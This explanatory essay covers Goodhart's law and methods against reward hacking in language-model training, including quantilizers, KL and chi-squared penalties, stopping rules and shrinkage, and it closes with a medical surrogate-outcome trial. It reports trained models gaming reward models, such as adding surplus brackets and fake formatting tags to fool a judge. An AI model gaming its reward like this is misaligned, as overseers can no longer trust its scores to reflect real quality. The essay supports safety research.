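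In principle, developers can examine a reward model's tails to help decide how hard to optimize. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of the goal and has a light enough tail, selecting hard enough on the proxy raises the goal as high as one likes. To examine the tails of real reward models, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. They added the search because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, which matters most for deciding when to stop.

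### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They define four outcomes as selection on M becomes more and more extreme:

- **No Goodhart:** M and G stay positively correlated, and expected G goes to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation goes to zero, but expected G still goes to its maximum.
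- **Weak:** expected G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** expected G goes to its minimum.

"Strong" is a more demanding label here than in the 2024 paper, where a negative correlation among the top scores was enough.

If G and the error are jointly normal and G has the larger variance, the outcome is benign, even if the two are correlated. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. For very high scores, expected G is roughly (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this ratio is one half, as in the earlier examples.

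The condition on the variances matters even when the tails are light. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = -1.5, the multiplier is -0.25, so every extra point of M lowers expected G by a quarter of a point, and it is best not to optimize at all. This could happen if, say, the answers that a reward model overrates most are usually the worst ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where G is small. The outcome is strong, and lighter tails make it worse. Doubling a high threshold for M cuts expected G to about a quarter when their shape parameter is 3, and to about a sixteenth when it is 5, which means a lighter tail. So a developer can't choose a stopping point from the weight of the tail alone, and also needs to know whether the biggest errors occur on the worst options. Their models don't include anyone who games the metric.

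The optimization method also matters. In training with a KL penalty, heavy-tailed errors can let a policy earn an enormous proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy and getting no better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids this severe failure for a broad class of rewards, though not for power laws. For that class, the highest proxy reward among n samples grows only as a power of the logarithm of n, so it rises fairly slowly even if n increases a thousandfold.

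### Stopping before quality falls

The rules so far require some way of measuring the goal. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for reinforcement learning that needs only an upper limit on how much the proxy differs from the true reward.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is then the angle between their directions.

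Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too, at least until the policy reaches a face of the solid. The policy then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. After one or more turns, its path may start to lower the true reward. Garrabrant's circle of feasible options works in much the same way.

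Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, so the step makes an angle of φ + θ with it. The true reward falls if that angle is more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. Developers can calculate cos φ without knowing the true reward, by dividing the proxy reward gained per unit of distance by the most that any direction could gain. They stop as soon as this ratio drops below sin θ, which is 50% if θ is 30° and about 17% if θ is 10°.

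Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and later dropped in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

This is because the rule guards against a drop in any true reward within the angle θ. At the stopping point, only one of these rewards is about to fall, and most of the others would keep rising. Four in five experiments had no drop to prevent, so the rule often gives up reward without preventing anything. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. They also suggest using it to decide when to gather more information about the true reward, which could be less of a sacrifice than stopping for good.

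The guarantee depends on θ. If developers set it too high, they only lose more reward, but if they set it too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Expert judgements of some policies can help developers estimate θ. Applying the rule to a language model would be even harder, because estimating the coordinates needed to locate a policy takes a lot of computation in large environments.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, and concludes that such systems need a principled limit on optimization. It considers strong Goodhart the plausible default, but the theorems on tails show only that the outcome depends on the tails and on how the error relates to the goal, and nobody has measured either for such systems.

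This argument is more persuasive about failures that can't be undone. Most stopping rules detect a decline after it has begun, which is acceptable in a training run because the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint. A school can't return to the state it was in before its teachers learned to game a test, and people who have lost control of an AI system can't go back either.

### Watching for signs of hacking

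Another option is to look for hacking directly instead of measuring quality. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping only what helps predict human preferences. They then compared the language model's answers during reinforcement learning with its answers beforehand.

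Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers and found that these consistently lay far from the earlier answers. The pattern held across four language models and fifteen datasets but didn't appear in a standard reward model. Their detector flags an answer if fewer than, for instance, 1% of ordinary answers would be that unusual, then calculates the share of answers flagged. They propose stopping optimization when that share becomes too high.

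This signal is available throughout training without any new human ratings, but it measures how unusual the answers are, so it should work best for extremal failures, in which optimization pushes the model toward unfamiliar answers. It could miss a failure in which the answers still look ordinary, and it could stop a run because the model had found a new and better way of answering. Someone would still have to check a few flagged answers to tell whether they were failures or improvements.

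In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions in which training changed the model's parameters shifted much more in hacking runs than in clean ones. This shift might signal when to stop, but they instead used it to restrict the parameter changes, which delayed the hacking.

Restricting or correcting a run, unlike ending it, lets the model keep learning. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, performance on outside benchmarks eventually declined. In other runs, a language model periodically read the answers, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote penalties against them.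 Those runs could continue for longer and ended with better results. Stopping at the first peak would have prevented the decline but missed the later improvement.

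## Limiting the strength of the optimizer

Designers can limit an optimizer from the start by keeping its choices close to behaviour they already trust. A stopping rule, by contrast, lets the optimizer run freely until something looks wrong. Quantilizers and KL penalties both keep choices close to trusted behaviour, but they measure closeness differently, so they protect against different harms.

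### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed quantilizers as a compromise between copying people and maximizing a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. The designer provides a proxy and a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some reasonably safe process, such as a competent person doing the job. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

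Suppose a person choosing among four actions would take them 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the time, in order from the lowest proxy score to the highest. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the top two, which together make up 10%. It takes the third action 80% of the time and the fourth 20%, whereas a maximizer would always take the fourth.

Each action therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, which here means ten times. If no cost is negative, the same limit applies to the expected cost of a decision. Expected cost is the sum of each action's cost multiplied by its probability, and each term in that sum grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The designer doesn't need to know what the costs are, or even to have thought of them.

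If q = 0.01 and the trusted person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is at most one in ten. A system that makes many decisions therefore needs an extremely safe trusted distribution.

Taylor showed that no method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer, but best-of-n comes close. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. On average, best-of-100 picks an answer at the 99.0th percentile by proxy score, and the quantilizer picks one at the 99.5th.

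In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) uses the limit on costs to derive a lower bound on the expected value of the goal. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy M exceeds the goal G in the trusted distribution. If M is never below G, the quantilizer's expected G is at least its expected M minus k/q.

This makes it possible to choose q. Suppose the trusted distribution spreads M evenly between 0 and 1, and k = 0.005. Copying the person (q = 1) guarantees an expected G of at least 0.495. With q = 0.1 the guarantee rises to 0.90, which is the best possible. With q = 0.01 it falls back to 0.495, because the larger possible loss cancels the gain in proxy score.

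### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If one demonstration in 200 games the proxy and ranks near the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will game the proxy half the time. The distribution also needs some variety. A very accurate model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose between.

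Carey's condition that the proxy never understates the goal is also demanding. Suppose half of the trusted actions have large hidden benefits and the other half equally large hidden harms. The proxy looks accurate on average, but the highest-scoring actions could all be harmful. If the hidden benefit of an action can be as large as 0.05 in the last example, the guarantee at q = 0.1 drops from 0.90 to 0.45, which is worse than copying the person. A milder q of about 0.33 would still guarantee 0.72. Without a limit on hidden benefits, only copying has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that such limits are generally unrealistic, because the actions of people and AI systems can bring astronomical benefits or harms.

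Risk can also grow faster when a disaster takes several decisions. The figure of one in ten for 1,000 decisions assumed that each decision carried its own risk of at most one in a million, whatever came before. Suppose instead that a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row. The trusted person takes each one once in a thousand decisions, and so takes all three once in a billion tries. If all three actions have high proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can take each with probability one in ten, and all three with probability one in a thousand. The quantilizer has then multiplied the risk by a million instead of a hundred.

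*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It finds that computing the result is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization, but it has to assume that costs are independent. A designer can avoid this assumption by applying the quantilizer once, to whole plans. The factor of 100 then holds for the whole plan, but the system optimizes less because it takes one plan from the top 1% instead of an action from the top 1% at every step.

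Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In another, a car had to reach the finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games and got lower true rewards than the quantilizers.

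The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but larger values of q brought no substantial improvement, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball. The systems were neural networks trained on 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers, and the strictest settings left few demonstrations to learn from.

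### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty doesn't rule out any answer that the reference policy might give. Training instead maximizes

expected M − β × KL.

KL is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The best new policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(M/β), where M is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 1, if one answer scores two points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

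Best-of-n has no penalty, but we can calculate how far it moves from the reference policy. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at u by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winner, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. In the earlier example with normal noise and equal variances, training can reach an expected G of the square root of the KL, which is 1.18 for n = 10 and 2.43 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n reaches 1.09 and 2.29.

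Limiting KL protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does. Suppose training raises the probability of a disastrous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred and otherwise leaves the policy unchanged. The disaster is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-10 sampling has a far higher KL, yet it makes the disaster at most ten times as likely.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

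*Catastrophic Goodhart* builds on this weakness. Its central proof moves a small amount of probability to answers with enormous proxy scores. Suppose the share of the reference policy's answers that score above t is 1/t³. If the new policy gives answers above 10,000 once in a thousand times, its average proxy score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference policy. If it gives answers above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Performance on the true goal does not improve, because these answers score high through error in the proxy and almost all the others are unchanged.

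If proxy scores have light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average score. For normally distributed scores, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed β, *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that the reward and KL both keep growing, which might still improve results on the actual goal. The danger is greater if developers cap KL or keep adjusting β to hit a KL target. The policy can then raise the proxy by making rare hacks more extreme, and make room for them under the cap by letting its ordinary answers get worse. Developers can prevent this by bounding the reward, but that has a drawback when some outcomes really are extremely good or bad. For example, a trading system with bounded rewards isn't trained to seek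 gains or avoid losses beyond those bounds.

Current reward models may not have this problem. The two in the study appeared to have light tails, though one test was ambiguous. The researchers also calculated that if, 1% of the time, a policy gave the highest-scoring text they had found, KL would be 13.35 nats and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

If the proxy's errors have light tails, something else has to explain why quality falls in experiments such as those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of its examples, quality G is normal with variance one, and the proxy equals G except when G is between -1 and 1, where it has normal noise with variance four. Nearly all extremely high scores then belong to middling answers with large positive errors. The paper puts the limit of expected G at 0,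 but it should be 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, optimizing harder stops helping, even though the noise has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality.

### Chi-squared over visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the KL penalty with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new probability / old probability) under the new policy, minus one. It also applies the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, rather than to its choice of action in a given state.

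Leaving out the logarithm makes a large difference for rare outcomes:

| Change to the reference policy | Largest increase in any answer's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 2.30 | 9 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.91 | 499 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 1,000 times | 6.91 | 999 |
| One-in-a-million answer, now one in 100 | 10,000 times | 0.08 | 100 |

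The last change is by far the smallest when measured by KL, but well above the best of 10 when measured by chi-squared. Limiting chi-squared also blocks the heavy-tailed trick. The policy that gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. As long as the proxy's variance is finite, a policy can't raise its average proxy score by more than the proxy's standard deviation times the square root of chi-squared.

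Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions of the trusted policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in G ≥ (gain in M − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r.

If r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. A policy that raises M by one standard deviation with a chi-squared of 1 raises G by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If it needs a chi-squared of 4 for the same gain in M, the minimum gain in G is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward might have fallen. The result applies only to policies that stay within states and actions the trusted policy sometimes reaches.

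Comparing states is useful because small changes in action can add up. One test environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The choice between comparing states and comparing actions matters for AI agents that take many steps, but the two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply.

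The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.33 | -1.15 |
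| Pandemic | Leaves out political costs | -12.26 | -29.57 | -12.20 | -11.17 |
| Glucose | Favours cheap treatment | -72.6 | -599.0 | -73.4 | -47.6 |
| Chatbot | Smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Each of these penalties prevented the worst failures, but the KL penalty on actions hardly improved on the trusted policy in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than it in the glucose task. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions improved on the trusted policy in every task.

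Much of the advantage seems to come from comparing states. In the glucose task, KL over states and actions reached -48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. In the pandemic task, KL over states alone did best, with -10.24. But comparing only states can hurt performance. In traffic, chi-squared over states alone scored -2.18, worse than KL on actions. Penalties on states are also harder to apply. Developers can calculate KL on actions directly, but to estimate the divergence over states, they have to train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

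### Gradient regularization and reference resets

Two 2026 studies by overlapping teams limit training without relying mainly on distance from the reference policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy. If two answers mean nearly the same thing but get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. They therefore penalize the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters. This steers training towards flatter regions, where the reward model should be more accurate.

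They also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. In theory, the best policy after i rounds is the same as with a single, weaker KL penalty of strength β/i, because each round multiplies an answer's probability by another e^(M/β). In practice, no single penalty strength they tried matched the resets. Late in each round, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the current model's answers, which suggests that the path of training matters as well as how far it moves the model.

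On a summarization task, a model with a billion parameters had a win rate of 62.2% with a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. Resets did not help the strongest of the four models, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

The researchers then compared the methods on general instructions and on school mathematics. The reward for mathematics came either from a rule that checked the format and the final answer or from a language model that judged the answer.

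| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 1.5 billion parameters (win rate) | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, judge, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, judge, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

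The KL penalty helped a great deal when the judge was easy to exploit. Without it, models learned to raise their scores by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With the more reliable rule, however, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight percentage points. A developer who adds the penalty as a routine precaution could lose that much accuracy for little protection.

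Gradient regularization did best in every row, and it adds little to training time because generating the answers takes far longer than updating the model. But its theory assumes that the proxy's errors are sharp. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, their method could steer the model into it. A reward model with a consistent preference for long answers might have such a region.

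### Discounting doubtful updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual training updates. In the kind of training it studies, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model changes the sign of a bad answer's advantage from negative to positive, training reinforces that answer.

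For each answer, the method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of the answer's advantage. This distance is the size of the advantage divided by how far the answer's internal features lie from the group's average. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/distance, where ε sets the degree of caution.

Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie 1 and 5 units from the average. Dividing the advantage by these numbers gives distances of 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first answer gets a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of -1, so training makes the second answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. The method gives a good score less weight when the answer is more unusual for its group.

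On the summarization task, the smallest model won 60.0% of comparisons with this method and 21.0% with standard training, which already included a KL penalty. On general instructions, standard training lowered the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 37.8% to 26.9%, while this method raised it to 48.6%. But for one model on the summarization task, this method scored 66.0%, about the same as standard training and below the 78.3% reached by a method that changes how the reward model is trained.

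Ono and colleagues also compared the new method with early stopping. Standard training's best quality, reached at a KL of about 100 nats, was still below the new method's final quality. KL is also a poor scale for comparing optimization pressure across methods, since best-of-n would need more than 10⁴³ candidates to reach 100 nats.

The new method didn't replace the KL penalty: when the penalty's coefficient β was only 0.001, quality collapsed with or without the new method. Ackermann and colleagues, in contrast, left out the KL penalty when they used gradient regularization. Both teams worked with small models and mostly used other models as judges, so it is too early to say whether developers of larger systems could do without a KL penalty.

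### Matching the bound to the mechanism

Quantilizers and chi-squared penalties suit extremal failure best, because options outside the familiar range are rare under the trusted policy, and both methods limit how much the optimizer favours rare options. A KL penalty can also work, as it did with the easily fooled judge, but it depends more on the proxy having light tails.

For regressional failure with normal noise, any bound lowers quality without any benefit, but with heavy-tailed noise a bound can be well worth having. In the earlier example, where one score in a thousand is faulty, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick a faulty score 10% of the time and reach an expected G of about 1.72, compared with 1.60 for the best of 100.

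A bound can sometimes help with causal failure, although it wouldn't help the person who plays basketball to get taller. The robot that stood where the tomatoes looked watered was also raising the proxy without advancing the goal, but a chi-squared penalty raised its true reward from 2.35 to 9.17. The penalty worked because the trusted policy seldom used this trick and because the robot could also score well by advancing the goal. If every way of raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged, a bound can at best return the system to where it started.

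An adversary may corrupt the trusted distribution. Suppose a funding agency draws winners at random from the top 10% of applications, and 2% of applicants inflate their figures enough to get into that group. They receive a fifth of the grants on average. If the practice spreads to 10% of applicants, cheaters receive all the grants. The lottery is a quantilizer, and its limit still holds, but only relative to a pool that now contains far more cheating. Weak incentives, which suit people who do several tasks, instead reduce the reason to cheat.

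"Bounded optimization" therefore covers several remedies, each requiring different knowledge from the designer. A quantilizer requires an estimate of how much harm the trusted distribution contains, and the right strength for a chi-squared penalty depends on the correlation r. Gradient regularization works only if the proxy's errors form sharp peaks. The designer also has to set the strength of the bound. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method they compared by checking results against the gold reward model, which a developer with only the proxy could not do.

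## Improving the measure

Improving the proxy is a generic remedy, but it still requires a diagnosis, because "measure better" can mean three different tasks. Taking more readings reduces noise. A statistical correction accounts for people having chosen an option because of its high score. Only an experiment can show whether raising the proxy also raises the goal. A designer who picks the wrong task can spend a lot of money on a more exact version of a misleading number.

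### Reducing noise

In the earlier best-of-n example, G and the noise both had a standard deviation of one, and the best of 100 candidates had an expected G of 1.77. Halving the noise's standard deviation raises this to 2.24. Searching ten times as many candidates with the original measure does only slightly better, at 2.29. With no noise, the best of 100 would average 2.51.

The simplest way to halve the noise is to measure each candidate four times and average the readings, provided their errors are independent. For 100 candidates, that takes 400 readings. Using the same 400 readings to measure 400 candidates once each gives an expected G of only 2.10, so here it is better to measure fewer candidates more precisely.

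Averaging can also make the result worse. The faulty scoring system from the same example replaces one score in a thousand with a huge random number. Taking four readings gives each candidate four chances of a faulty score, and one huge number is enough to dominate an average. With 100 candidates, expected G drops from 1.60 with single readings to 1.50 with averages of four. Taking the median of the four readings instead gives about 2.20, because a single huge number has little effect on a median. So even reducing noise requires knowing what kind of noise it is.

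### Faulty tests in AI benchmarks

Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that occurs every time. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, gives a model real problems from open-source software and runs automatic tests on its solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Averaging a model's results over repeated runs would make its score on these problems more precise but wouldn't correct the error, because the tests would still reject correct solutions.

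OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the audit was well suited to finding tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the other 362 problems, which models usually pass. Lenient tests matter more for reward hacking because they let a model score well with bad code.

OpenAI also found that the training data for leading models included some of the problems. Repairing the tests wouldn't solve this, because a model can pass even a sound test by reproducing a memorized solution. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

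The research organization Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a measure with no systematic error will disappoint people who use it to choose. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one will on average be too high, an effect also known as regressional Goodhart.

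Suppose three options are all worth nothing, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, so analysts who choose that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment averages 0.54, and the analysts pick the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these numbers. It corrects a mistake in the original simulation that had greatly understated the problem, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for values one standard deviation apart.

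Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have guessed beforehand, which statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess,

where α = 1/(1 + (spread of the errors / spread of the true values)²).

If the two spreads are equal, α is one half, which is why a score of 4 earlier meant an expected G of 2. When the errors are normal and every option has the same α and the same prior guess, shrinkage improves the forecast but doesn't change the ranking.

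Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are more precise than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50.

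The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through a similar problem with charities. Their true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, average zero and have a standard deviation of 100. Estimates for well-tested charities have errors with a standard deviation of 50, and for speculative ones it is 200. Suppose the best-looking charity of each type has the following estimate:

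| Charity | Estimate | α | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Speculative | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |

The speculative charity looks twice as good before the adjustment and half as good after it.

In titotal's simulations with 15 speculative and 15 well-tested charities, a donor who went by the raw estimates chose a speculative charity 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and funded the well-tested charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives on average. A donor who used the adjusted estimates did better still, choosing a well-tested charity 90% of the time and the right type of charity about three-quarters of the time.

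The simulated donor knew both spreads, but a real one sees only the estimates, which mix true differences with errors. If the speculative errors had a standard deviation of 100 instead of 200, α would be 0.5, the speculative charity's adjusted estimate would be 200, and it would win after all. A donor who misjudges the spread could therefore make a worse choice with the correction than without it.

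titotal points out further difficulties. Similar charities may share some of their errors, which makes the curse weaker, so a correction that treats the errors as independent goes too far. Evaluators may also have discounted doubtful results already. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from follow-ups of one experiment, and shrinking the result again would partly count the same doubt twice. GiveWell doesn't correct explicitly for the curse and relies on close scrutiny of each programme. titotal isn't fully persuaded by this, since scrutinizing programmes one at a time takes no account of the selection among them.

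Businesses have the same problem when they compare versions of a product in randomized experiments (A/B tests) and adopt the winners. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the remedy for these tests in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

A correction can be useful even when every option has the same kind of noise, if the errors are unusual. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the true value is normally distributed with variance one, and each reading is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. A reading of 11 almost certainly means a true value of 1, while a reading of -8 almost certainly means 2. Someone who knows how the errors work should therefore prefer the option that reads -8.

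*Embedded Agency* also cautions that such corrections are trustworthy only if the prior assumptions allow for what is really going on. This is hard to ensure against extremal Goodhart, since the optimizer may have found a proposal that looks good because those assumptions overlook its flaws.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Even a precise and properly shrunken estimate of the proxy doesn't show whether raising the proxy raises the goal. Medical researchers often use a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, such as survival. For heart attack survivors, one surrogate was the number of extra heartbeats starting in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress the beats.

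US regulators had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for certain heart rhythm problems, and doctors also prescribed them widely for milder cases. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), eligible patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms.

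Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on 2,309 patients and used portable heart monitors to see whether the beats became less frequent. They did in 1,727 patients. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to continue with an active drug or take a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy for every patient in this part of the trial.

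*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Arrhythmia deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The trial's safety board was surprised, and the investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

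The trial continued with moricizine in patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators ended this part early too, because too many patients on moricizine had died of heart problems in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit seemed unlikely.

Counting the extra beats more accurately would not have revealed the danger, because the monitors had already shown correctly that the drugs suppressed them.

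A more moderate target wouldn't have revealed the harm either. According to the medical site 2 Minute Medicine, patients qualified if a drug suppressed 80-90% of their arrhythmia. If doctors had aimed to suppress half, they might have used lower doses, and perhaps fewer patients would have died. But patients would still have been taking the drugs, and their heart monitors would still have shown improvement.

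Doctors were also unlikely to notice in their own practice that the drugs were causing deaths, because some heart attack survivors die anyway and each doctor saw too few deaths to tell the difference. At the rates in the trial, a doctor with 20 patients on the drugs would expect 1.5 deaths in ten months, compared with 0.6 if those patients were not taking them.

Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Without a placebo group, comparing these patients would have wrongly suggested that suppression saves lives. CAST avoided this mistake by selecting only patients who responded to the drugs and then randomly assigning them to keep taking a drug or switch to a placebo.

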